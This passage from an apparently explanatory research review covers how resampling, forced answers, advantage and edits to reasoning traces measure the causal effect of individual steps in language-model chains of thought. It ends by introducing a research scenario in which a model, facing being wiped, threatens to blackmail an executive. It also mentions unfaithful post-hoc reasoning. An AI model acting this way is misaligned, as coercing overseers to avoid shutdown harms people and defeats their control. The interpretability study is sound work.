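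A stricter test prevents almost all false alarms but misses most real changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in simulations with 50 rollouts per step. Testing each step separately for a change of more than 10 points found about 40 percent of 20-point jumps, but wrongly flagged at least one step in 14 to 25 percent of traces with no change. A standard correction for multiple tests reduced that share to at most 0.2 percent, but the test then found fewer than 5 percent of the 20-point jumps.

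Du and colleagues got much better results by pooling rollouts from neighbouring steps. If the outcome distribution stays level for 25 steps on either side of a jump, the comparison uses 1,250 rollouts on each side instead of 50, and its standard error falls from 10 points to 2. In the simulations, their method found 73 to 77 percent of the 20-point jumps and wrongly flagged a jump in fewer than 4 in 10,000 flat traces.

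This approach is weak in that it assumes changes are sudden. When the researchers simulated a gradual rise over five steps, the method attributed it to a single step 81 percent of the time. They estimate that a minority of real traces change gradually, between 4 and 13 percent when measured by how often rollouts matched the original answer.

### The cost of a full analysis

A rollout from the middle of a trace has to generate everything that follows. In an average *Thought Anchors* trace of 4,208 tokens, about 2,100 tokens remain at a typical sentence, assuming that rollouts end up about as long as the original. Taking 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences therefore requires

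144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens

This is about 7,000 times the length of the trace. Generating that much text would cost about $1,200 at Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2, which is $40 per million output tokens. Detecting changes of 10 points between neighbouring sentences would take 392 rollouts per sentence and almost 120 million tokens in total. Resampling at every token instead of every sentence, with 100 rollouts per token, would take nearly 900 million tokens.

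The cost grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more positions to resample from and each rollout is longer. A trace of 128,000 tokens is about 30 times as long as the average in *Thought Anchors*. If its sentences were the same length, analyzing it would take about 28 billion tokens and cost over a million dollars at the same price.

Because the answers were short, Bigelow and colleagues generated only about a million tokens for each GPT-3.5 answer in 2024, at a cost of about $2. They found about as many breaks with 10 to 20 continuations per token as with 30. This suggests they could have spent less, but the estimate from 30 continuations is also noisy, so the comparison can't show how accurate either estimate is.

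Another option is to spread the rollouts over many traces. In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the results within each group. A single rollout provides almost no evidence about one sentence, but averaging hundreds can reveal the effect of a recurring kind of remark, such as that a candidate is overqualified. This does not necessarily save tokens, since for traces of equal length it uses five times as many as taking 100 rollouts per sentence from one trace. It also cannot show where a particular trace changed course.

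### Forking Fast

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied outcome distributions with very little noise to find a method that requires less compute. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model, at every token, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, at every sentence because its traces are longer. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely alternative token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The main data set contains 1.77 billion tokens.

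The curves showing each answer's share look jagged with 20 samples. With 1,000, they are smooth or drift slowly for long stretches and then jump at a few forking points.

To measure the noise, the researchers divided the 1,000 samples into separate groups and compared the outcome distributions from each. Their measure was the total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of answer k in the two distributions. If one group splits 50 to 50 between two answers and the other splits 60 to 40, the distance is 0.10.

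Random sampling should make this distance fall in proportion to 1/√S, which is a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. For the two heavily sampled questions, the fitted slope was −0.49, and the measured distances were within 2 percent of what pure sampling noise would produce. For the full set of questions, the slope is given as −0.48 for both models in the main text, but as −0.48 and −0.46 in an appendix.

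The 1,000-sample curves themselves are better evidence than the square-root law that the underlying curves are smooth. So is the finding that estimates become more accurate when they also use data from neighbouring positions, since that data would make them worse if neighbouring distributions really differed at every token. The square-root law alone does not show smoothness, because independent rollouts from one position would follow it even if the next position had a completely different distribution.

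### Smoothing between the forks

The researchers built this borrowing into a statistical model with three stages. First, an algorithm called PELT, which Du and colleagues also use, cuts the base path into segments. It chooses the cuts that best fit the answer counts, with a penalty for each extra cut. Within each segment, the model then estimates the distribution at each position by pooling the counts around it, giving more weight to nearby positions. It never pools across a cut, so it can follow a slow drift without blurring a sudden jump. If ten neighbouring positions with 30 rollouts each have the same distribution and count equally, pooling them reduces the standard error from 9 points to 3.

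The third stage chooses the settings, including the penalty for cuts and the width of the pooling window. With 20 samples per position, the software fits the model to 16 of them, tests the model's predictions on the other 4, and repeats this until each group of 4 has been used for testing.

The table shows how many times more raw rollouts would give the same accuracy as the smoothed estimate:

| Rollouts per position | Llama, every fourth token | Llama, every token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
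|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

For the reasoning model, 30 smoothed rollouts per sentence are therefore about as accurate as 93 raw ones. If this carried over to the traces in *Thought Anchors*, a full analysis would need about 9 million tokens instead of 30 million. With 100 rollouts per sentence, smoothing adds almost no accuracy.

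Researchers can also save tokens by resampling at fewer positions. For a fixed budget, raw estimates were more accurate overall with wider spacing, but with smoothing the spacing made little difference. Wide spacing is risky near forks, where the average error on Llama with 30 rollouts per position rose from 0.07 with resampling every fourth token to 0.16 with resampling every sixteenth. Even wider spacing hardly increased the error, because resampling every sixteenth token already missed the fork.

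### Where smoothing fails

Smoothing helps least at the largest forks, which are often what a researcher most wants to find. It improved accuracy around changes of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, but not around changes of at least 0.15. Around changes of at least 0.20, which occurred in 21 questions, the smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw data.

One possible reason is that some of the smaller forks are not real. The researchers located forks by comparing neighbouring positions in the 200-sample data. If a model is evenly split between two answers and one next token dominates, sampling noise alone produces a difference of more than 0.10 about 5 percent of the time. The true curve is flat at these false forks, so smoothing helps there. Noise almost never produces a difference of 0.20, so the largest forks are a better test of whether the method preserves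 real jumps.

The cuts matter even when they do not improve on the raw data. In one DeepSeek example, pooling without cuts gave an error of 0.27 near a fork, compared with 0.01 for the full model. But the model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. On the questions used to develop it, its 90 percent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 percent of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them. A practical approach might be to find candidate forks with a smoothed analysis that takes little compute, then take several hundred fresh rollouts on either side of each.

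### Chaos or sampling noise?

Bigelow's two studies, written with different colleagues, give rather different impressions. The 2024 paper describes GPT-3.5's dynamics as "considerably more chaotic than high confidence final answers might suggest". The 2026 paper concludes that most of the jitter comes from sampling rather than from the model's sensitivity to each token.

The earlier work gives good evidence that some single tokens matter a lot. In the question about the actress, the leading answer had about a 40 percent share at the first token, while the probabilities at the end suggested almost complete confidence in Mia Sara. That change is far larger than the 9-point standard error for 30 samples, and it persisted at later positions, each with its own rollouts.

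The evidence about small fluctuations is much weaker, because 30 samples cannot distinguish them from noise. The change-point software also tended to report false breaks when the outcome distribution barely moved, so the researchers adjusted its noise setting by hand. The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its own probability. If the continuations were already sampled from the model, this would count probability twice, since likely continuations are sampled more often, and the estimate would be noisier than one from 30 equally weighted samples.

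*Forking Fast* shows that most small fluctuations disappear with enough samples, at least in the two models it tested. It did not repeat the GPT-3.5 experiments, so it cannot show how many of the breaks reported in 2024 were real. Both papers describe long stable stretches separated by sudden changes. Du and colleagues report a similar pattern in mathematics solutions from three Qwen3 models, including traces with hundreds of steps. They found significant drift in 11 to 15 percent of the segments between jumps, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

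The outcome distribution can also be smooth when the text is chaotic, because changing one token can alter every later sentence while barely changing the mix of final answers.

### How far the results extend

*Forking Fast* covers two small models and questions with four possible answers, plus a category for anything else. It limits continuations to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek, far below the average trace length in *Thought Anchors*. This limit may create forks. In one DeepSeek example, the outcome distribution changes where continuations stop reaching an answer, which could mean only that they hit the token limit. An open-ended task would also need a way to decide when two differently worded outcomes count as the same.

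The base paths came from greedy decoding, so their forks may not be typical of sampled traces. The researchers developed the smoothing model on only two questions, though they tested it on many more. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

Researchers could avoid much of the resampling by reading the outcome distribution from the model's activations. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used activations to predict a model's uncertainty during its reasoning, and found that the model was easier to steer at tokens where it was more uncertain. Researchers would still need resampled data to check such predictions on a new model or task.

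### Who can resample a trace?

Resampling requires software that can continue a partial trace. Anyone with a model's weights can do this, but access to closed models has become more restricted. The GPT-3.5 study used an OpenAI interface that continued any text it received. OpenAI had already labelled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the study's version of GPT-3.5, so outside researchers can probably no longer repeat the original experiment.

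Anthropic once encouraged users to write the beginning of Claude's response and let the model continue (*Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*). According to *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, both models now return an error if a user tries this. Claude Fable 5.2 uses the same interface. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning trace of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, although users can ask for a summary. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' models, Fable 5.1 also rejects changes to the temperature or top-p.

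In a conversation with several turns, users receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with their next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Fable 5.2 now returns an error if anyone has edited the conversation before an encrypted block. Anthropic added this check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. An outsider should still be able to send the same unedited conversation many times and compare what Claude does next to estimate the distribution of outcomes between turns, but finding a fork inside the reasoning requires the developer's cooperation or a model with open weights.

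## How is the causal effect of one reasoning step measured?

An outcome distribution describes one point in a trace. Researchers measure the effect of a single step by comparing two such distributions, and their measures differ mainly in which two they compare. Depending on that choice, the same sentence can seem decisive or almost irrelevant.

### Tokens, sentences or paragraphs

Researchers first have to decide how to divide the trace. Bigelow and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5 at every token. Bogdan and colleagues resampled at every sentence, which gives 10 to 30 times fewer steps. Du and colleagues cut wherever the model leaves a blank line, but this still divides a small reasoning model's traces into hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than 1,000. Bachmann and colleagues cut each trace into 20 chunks regardless of wording. At the average trace length in *Thought Anchors*, each chunk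 would contain about 210 tokens, or seven sentences.

Large units hide detail. If one sentence raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and the next lowers it by 30, a chunk that contains both appears to have no effect. The size of the unit also affects which alternatives are available. If a model continues the same text twice, the two next sentences often have the same meaning, but the two next paragraphs rarely do.

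### Forcing an early answer

The simplest measure needs no long rollouts. The researcher cuts the trace after a sentence, adds a few words that make the model answer at once, and records the answer. If fᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance of sentence i = distance between fᵢ₋₁ and fᵢ

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) credits Lanham and colleagues with introducing this kind of curve, which shows how the early answer changes along the trace.

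JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz used the technique in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* to follow a model as it judged invented criminal cases. After each sentence of its reasoning, they inserted "VERDICT:" and subtracted the logit of "guilty" from that of "innocent". Each measurement takes one forward pass. In one trace, a sentence about the large quantity of drugs moved the difference sharply towards guilty. The next sentence gave the defendant's explanation for owning a scale and moved it back.

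When a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its answer depends on what it can work out immediately, which may differ from what it would conclude if it continued. A sentence that proposes a good plan therefore gets little credit, because the model has not yet carried out the plan. The sentence that completes the calculation gets most of the credit.

### Alternatives from the model itself

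Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish generating. It also uses the randomness of sampling to produce plausible alternatives for comparison. In activation patching, the researcher has to invent the comparison, which is hard in the middle of a trace.

The resulting rollouts form a natural experiment with less confounding than most. Rollouts from the same cut share the same preceding text, and since that text is the complete state, they are identical until the sampler draws different tokens. Chance alone determines which sentence each rollout gets, whereas patients who choose to take a drug may differ from those who refuse it in ways that also affect their health. If rollouts with one sentence succeed more often than rollouts with another, and the gap is too large to be sampling error, the choice of sentence caused the gap. The experiment does not show which feature of the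 sentence was responsible, because two sentences can differ in plan, length and tone at once.

Write Aᵢ for the distribution of final answers when the model continues after sentence Sᵢ, and A′ᵢ for the distribution when it first writes a new sentence Tᵢ in that place. Resampling importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D(A′ᵢ ‖ Aᵢ) = Σ A′ᵢ(a) · ln(A′ᵢ(a) / Aᵢ(a))

The sum runs over all final answers a. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats.

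Many of the new sentences will say the same thing as the original in other words, and those rollouts reveal nothing about what happens without the idea. Counterfactual importance, which Bogdan and colleagues introduced for this reason, keeps only the rollouts whose new sentence has a different meaning:

D(A′ᵢ given Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ ‖ Aᵢ)

To compare meanings, they turn each sentence into a vector with a small embedding model and treat two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. This cut-off is convenient, but it isn't based on where sentences start to differ in meaning.

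Estimates of counterfactual importance become unreliable when the context almost determines the sentence, because few rollouts replace it with a sentence different enough to pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate has high variance when fewer than about ten rollouts pass. Macar and colleagues add that an idea removed at one point may return a few sentences later.

The KL divergence has drawbacks too. It does not show whether a sentence helped or hurt, so one that raises success from 50 to 90 percent gets the same score, 0.51 nats, as one that lowers it from 50 to 10 percent. Du and colleagues also object that it counts shifts among irrelevant answers. If the right answer keeps a 50 percent share while two wrong answers, at 40 and 10 percent, swap shares, the score is 0.42 nats even though the chance of success has not changed.

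### Effects on later sentences

A step can also matter because of what it leads the model to write next. Bogdan and colleagues measure this with a difference between two shares:

importance(i → j) = share of rollouts containing a sentence like Sⱼ when Sᵢ is kept − the same share when the model resamples from Sᵢ

A sentence counts as "like" Sⱼ if its similarity is at least 0.8.

They applied this to a trace about the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s the printer needs. The right answer is 188 − 98 = 90, but the model counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets 187 − 98 = 89. The sentence that states this result raises the chance of a later remark, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 24 points. That remark raises the chance that the model goes through each step again by 32 points. Near the end, the model writes that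 it will recheck the hundreds place, although its count there was already correct. This sentence raises the chance of the final statement of the answer by 41 points.

Large effects like these are probably real. But the analysis covers 496 pairs drawn from 32 sentences, and one effect the paper highlights is only 6 points, which is within the sampling error for 100 rollouts on each side. The published procedure also keeps replacements that mean the same as the original sentence, which makes real effects look smaller.

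### Potential and advantage

Bachmann and colleagues track the chance of success directly. The potential of a partial trace c is

pot(c) = P(final answer is right | c)

The share of right answers among 128 rollouts is an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly from a partial trace. Each rollout may use up to 32,000 tokens minus the length of the partial trace, so starting later does not increase the total budget.

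Du and colleagues use the same quantity under its name in reinforcement learning, the value V(s), where s is the text so far. The advantage of a step a is the change in value from adding it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the chance of success once the step is in the text. Success can mean reaching the right answer or reaching the same answer as the original trace. Advantage under the second definition is called self-advantage, and it also works for studying how a model reached a wrong answer. Unlike the KL divergence, advantage has a sign, which shows whether the step raised or lowered the chance of success. The advantages of consecutive sentences also sum to the advantage of the paragraph they form.

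Two steps with similar wording can have very different advantages. In one geometry trace, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer stays the same. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This uncovers a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52 to 94 percent.

Advantage and counterfactual importance can disagree sharply. Suppose that 90 percent of rollouts succeed after a certain sentence, 50 percent succeed after alternatives with a different meaning, and the model writes the sentence 80 percent of the time. The contrast with the alternatives is 40 points, and the counterfactual importance is

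0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

But the chance of success just before the sentence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent, because most rollouts from that point include the sentence anyway. The sentence's advantage is therefore only 90 − 82 = 8 points, and an alternative's is 50 − 82 = −32 points.

If the model writes the sentence with probability q, its advantage is the contrast multiplied by 1 − q. The table keeps the contrast at 40 points and varies q:

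| Chance that the model writes the sentence | Success rate before it | Advantage (points) | Resampling importance (nats) | Counterfactual importance (nats) | Alternatives per 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 32 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 80 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 50 |
| 80% | 82% | 8 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 20 |
| 99% | 89.6% | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 1 |

Counterfactual importance stays the same, but the number of rollouts used to estimate it falls from 80 to one. Resampling importance falls as advantage falls. By this arithmetic, resampling importance would tend to underrate sentences that the model nearly always repeats, whereas Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overrate them. Noise does push small scores up, because an estimated KL divergence is never negative.

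Advantage is the better measure for explaining why one run did better than expected, but the contrast with alternatives is more useful for finding out how much an idea helps.

### Indispensable steps that score near zero

Suppose a solution requires a long multiplication, which the model gets right in 99 of 100 rollouts. With the right product, 90 percent of rollouts reach the right final answer, and with a wrong product none do. The chance of success just before the multiplication is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 percent, so getting the product right raises it by less than one percentage point, even though no rollout can succeed without the right product.

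Bachmann and colleagues also argue, using long multiplication, that a flat potential does not mean the model could skip the step. In an example from Du and colleagues, a strong model evaluating a logical expression reaches the right answer from any point, so working out one part of the expression has zero advantage, even though the answer depends on that part. They do not regard this as a flaw, because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict from the earlier text.

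This distinction affects how to read Du and colleagues' results on whole traces. They sorted traces by how the value changes from start to finish, counting it as high wherever it was confidently above 50 percent. When they switched Qwen3-1.7B to its thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace first, the share of traces whose value stayed high throughout rose from 24 to 61 percent. Moving from the 1.7B model to the 8B model without thinking raised that share from 25 to 39 percent. They conclude that thinking and scale help mostly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

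That claim is stronger than the measurements support. A high value at the first step means that the model will probably succeed if it continues reasoning, since every rollout used to estimate the value includes that further reasoning. The model might do badly if it had to answer immediately. The study also excluded thinking traces with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which probably included many of the hardest problems.

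Other steps score near zero because they are superfluous. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which online readers strongly agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. One version of the prompt included a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. Without the hint, 58 percent of traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 15 percent with the hint. The model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time, so the hint seems to have determined most answers before the reasoning started.

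Advantage cannot distinguish this kind of empty reasoning from a multiplication the model does reliably, because resampling produces little variation in either case. Forcing the model to answer at the start of the trace might distinguish them. If it gives the same answer without reasoning, the reasoning was probably unnecessary.

### Which kinds of sentence matter

In *Thought Anchors*, GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Active computation made up 33 percent of sentences, recalling facts 20 percent, planning 16 percent and managing uncertainty (including doubts, changes of mind and backtracking) 14 percent.

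Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact-recall sentences. Forcing an answer gave a very different ranking, with computation at the top. This is consistent with how the measures work, because a plan affects the answer through the calculations that follow it, and forcing an answer prevents those calculations. The counterfactual importance result also held for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

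It is less clear whether the ranking holds elsewhere. Du and colleagues found that computation and uncertainty-management steps were most often consequential in correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. Their use of advantage can't easily explain why computation ranks high, because advantage is lower for steps that a model performs reliably. A more likely reason is that such a small model often gets its calculations wrong, so a correct one is real progress toward the answer. The units also differ, and a block of text between blank lines can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out.

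JeaniceK and colleagues resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning on 18 ambiguous legal cases and found that the most important sentences usually recalled facts. They suspect that judging a case depends more on combining many facts than on planning a sequence of steps. The project lasted five days and used invented cases, so it is weak evidence about legal reasoning in general, but it suggests that the most important kinds of sentence vary by task.

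### From 20 bits to 19

The best-known example in *Thought Anchors* is a question about how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Counting four bits for each of the five digits gives the obvious answer, 20, but the first 6 is 0110 when padded to four bits, and a zero at the front of a number does not count.

The model starts with the shortcut. Between sentences 6 and 12, it counts the digits, multiplies by four and writes that the number would have 20 bits, while the share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily. In sentence 12, it writes that it should check the result by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 is a proposal to calculate the number's decimal value and find how many bits that value needs. The share of correct rollouts jumps at this sentence, and no other sentence in the trace has higher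 counterfactual importance.

The model adds up the five digits' values and gets 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits. The model writes that this conflicts with its earlier answer and repeats the calculations. In sentence 66 it writes that leading zeros may not count, but it continues to switch between 19 and 20 for several more sentences. From that point on, every rollout reaches the right answer.

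Sentence 13 is important, although it contains no calculation and doesn't mention leading zeros. Forcing an answer right after it doesn't reveal its importance, because the model has not yet calculated anything. Someone reading the trace might well pick sentence 41, where 19 first appears, or sentence 66, which explains the mistake, as more important.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 when they resampled it. Two led to the right answer and three to a wrong one. "Let me think about the conversion process" failed, while "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is almost the same plan as the original, succeeded. This suggests that the plan mattered and not its exact wording. The filter for meaning matters because counting such a paraphrase as an alternative makes sentence 13 look less important than it is.

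### How the chance of success changes along a trace

Bachmann and colleagues studied how the potential changes over a whole trace instead of one sentence at a time. They generated 128 answers to each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024 and kept the correct ones, leaving out questions that a model always solved. Estimating the potential at 20 points with 128 rollouts each takes about 1,280 times as many tokens as the trace itself. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* uses small classifiers to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations, which might avoid the need to generate so many tokens.

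The study defines four patterns. An insight is a rise in potential of at least 40 points from one chunk to the next, not counting the end of the trace. A tangent is a drop of at least 30 points, which may span several chunks. In a late spike, the potential is still below 5 percent at the second-to-last point. A curve is monotone if it never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

| Model | Reasoning model | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes | Monotone |
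|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The insights are the most informative result because they show that much of the difficulty often lies in one short stretch. When a model answers a hard question correctly, the potential rises from low to high, but an even rise over 20 chunks would add at most 5 points per chunk, compared with 40 points for an insight. Insights were less common on MATH-500 (19 to 30 percent of traces), where models more often have a good chance from the start.

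The paper's claim that reasoning models go on more tangents is true within the Qwen family but not across the whole table, since both Llama models went on more tangents than Qwen3-32B. The last column is also hard to interpret because, with 128 rollouts per point, a curve that was truly flat at 50 percent would fail the monotonicity test more than half the time.

Bachmann and colleagues were surprised that potential often falls within correct traces, because they had proved that the average potential of correct traces never falls from one token to the next. The theorem concerns only the average, so potential can still fall in individual traces. The average rises because selecting correct traces favors steps that make success more likely. In the earlier example, the chance of success is 82 percent before the sentence. The sentence appears in 80 percent of all runs but in 88 percent of correct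 runs, so the average potential of correct runs is 85 percent after that point. Selection guarantees this average rise, so it is not evidence of good reasoning.

Late spikes in potential usually mean that the model guessed. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without raising the potential, then gives the correct answer, 80, while stating that its reasoning does not support that answer. Guessing was much rarer on MATH-500, where at most 1.8 percent of traces had a late spike.

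The steps that are hard for a model can also differ from those that are hard for a person. One question is about a woman who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. When a small Qwen2.5 model sets up two equations and solves them for her speed, the potential barely rises. It rises much more when the model substitutes the speed to find how long she spent in the shop. In another trace, the potential jumps at the word "corresponding". The researchers suspect that this word pushes the model to write down the numbers it has found, because without it the model tends to continue with unnecessary calculations and get them wrong.

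A high potential late in a trace does not prove that the trace contains anything special. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests whether fresh computation with the same total budget could do as well as continuing from a given point. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point whose value fresh computation could not reproduce.

### Giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's trace

Some insights should help any solver. For example, the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is much easier to find if you know that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)². With n = 28, simple arithmetic then gives 869. Bachmann and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from such insights by giving weak models the first part of a stronger model's solution and letting them finish.

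Qwen3-0.6B received partial traces from Qwen3-32B and from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, received part of a solution by Qwen3-235B. Receiving as little as 20 percent of the text clearly raised accuracy, and the weaker models solved problems they had not solved alone. Traces from a model in the same family helped more, but Qwen3-0.6B also benefited from GPT-OSS-20B's traces, which are written quite differently.

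The 20 percent figure means different things in the two experiments. The Qwen2.5 models received the clean solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after it finished reasoning, rather than its raw trace. The first fifth of such a solution can state the right approach without any of the failed ones, so it may help far more than the first fifth of a trace.

These experiments also lack the advantage that resampling has as a natural experiment, because the weak model would rarely have written the borrowed text itself. Its success rate therefore depends both on how good the ideas are and on how well it can continue from unfamiliar text.

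## Why can editing or deleting a step give the wrong answer?

Unfamiliar text is also a problem in simpler, older experiments in which researchers change or delete a step in a model's own trace and check whether the answer changes. A step can matter even when the answer stays the same, because the model may correct the change or write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. It may also ignore an inserted sentence that does not fit what came before.

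### Planting a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that many later studies adapted. The truncation test is the forced early answer described above. In the mistake test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain of thought to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the question states that 30 percent of a fictional population own a TV and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The planted mistake changes 24 percent to 20 percent. The model then calculates 6 percent instead of 7.2 percent, which is not one of the answer options, and picks 4.67 percent.

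Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A score of 0 means the final answer never changed. The mistake test gave 0.52 for algebra problems and 0.07 for easy science questions. The truncation test gave 0.44 and 0.02, respectively. They interpret a low score as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning after the answer was settled, though they do not treat either test as conclusive.

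Their traces averaged only four sentences, which left little room for later correction. A reasoning model may write more than a hundred sentences after a planted mistake. If each sentence had a 3 percent chance of exposing the mistake, the model would catch it 11 percent of the time within four sentences and 99 percent within 140. The answer would then stay the same because the model checked its reasoning, not because it ignored it.

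### Planted errors and natural ones

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested such corrections. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers placed this reasoning at the start of the trace and let the model being tested continue.

On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. In one example, the trace concludes that the answer is $20, but the model then correctly answers $18. The models corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 43 percent of cases on GSM8K and 82 percent on MATH-500.

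Phan and colleagues propose that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would instead conclude that the calculation in the trace hardly mattered. The models might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again when they wrote the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, and some models still recovered the right answer from the faulty trace.

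Models seem to recover from their own errors much less often. In unedited traces, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 percent of all samples. This figure understates how often models recover, because most traces contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. Among the traces that did contain one, the models recovered in 0 to 11 percent, depending on the model and benchmark.

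That is still far below the rate for planted errors, but the planted errors were in problems the model usually solves, while its own errors occur mostly on problems that are hard for it. The mistake test therefore shows how a model handles an obvious error in an easy problem, which may be little evidence of how it handles its own errors.

### Text that does not fit

Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it could not. Handwritten sentences are usually off-policy, and sentences that the same model wrote in a different context can be too.

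An edit can mislead when it leaves text that is very improbable in its context. The model has rarely had to continue from anything like it, so its response may depend more on the mismatch than on the idea the researcher wanted to test. The edit is not a problem merely because a researcher made it. The text is the model's complete state, so typing "Wait" into a trace has exactly the same effect as the model sampling "Wait" at that point.

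One remedy is to make the edit resemble the model's own writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses GPT-5 to make the smallest possible changes to each model's reasoning, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that the reasoning implies a wrong answer but keeps its original style.

A model may not follow an edited step even if the edit matches its style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's choice was stable. They then inserted reasoning that favoured the other option, cut it off mid-sentence, and let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 49 percent of the time. In about half of those cases, it still identified the inserted text as its own when asked. In further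 tests, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognized that the text wasn't theirs, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

Models can therefore resist an edit without detecting it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open reasoning models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting changes, even when warned that someone might have edited their reasoning. When told that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step, the models located it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases on one set of questions. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. If a model doesn't report an edit, that is therefore weak evidence that the edit didn't affect its reasoning.

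Where the text is added in the conversation also matters. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut each failed trace from Qwen3-4B at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. Adding "Wait", "Hmm" or an instruction to solve the problem differently hardly changed the success rate, and did about as well as adding the word "turtle". But when the researchers closed the model's turn and sent the same text as a new user message, the success rate rose substantially.

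A researcher who had tried only the first version might have concluded that suggesting a change of approach has no effect. However, the new message also ends the old attempt and starts another within a fixed token limit, so some of the gain may come from the model finishing before it reaches that limit.

### Inserting doubts into a blackmail plan

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy text in a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. The researchers also used a whistleblowing scenario in which the model may reveal private information to others.

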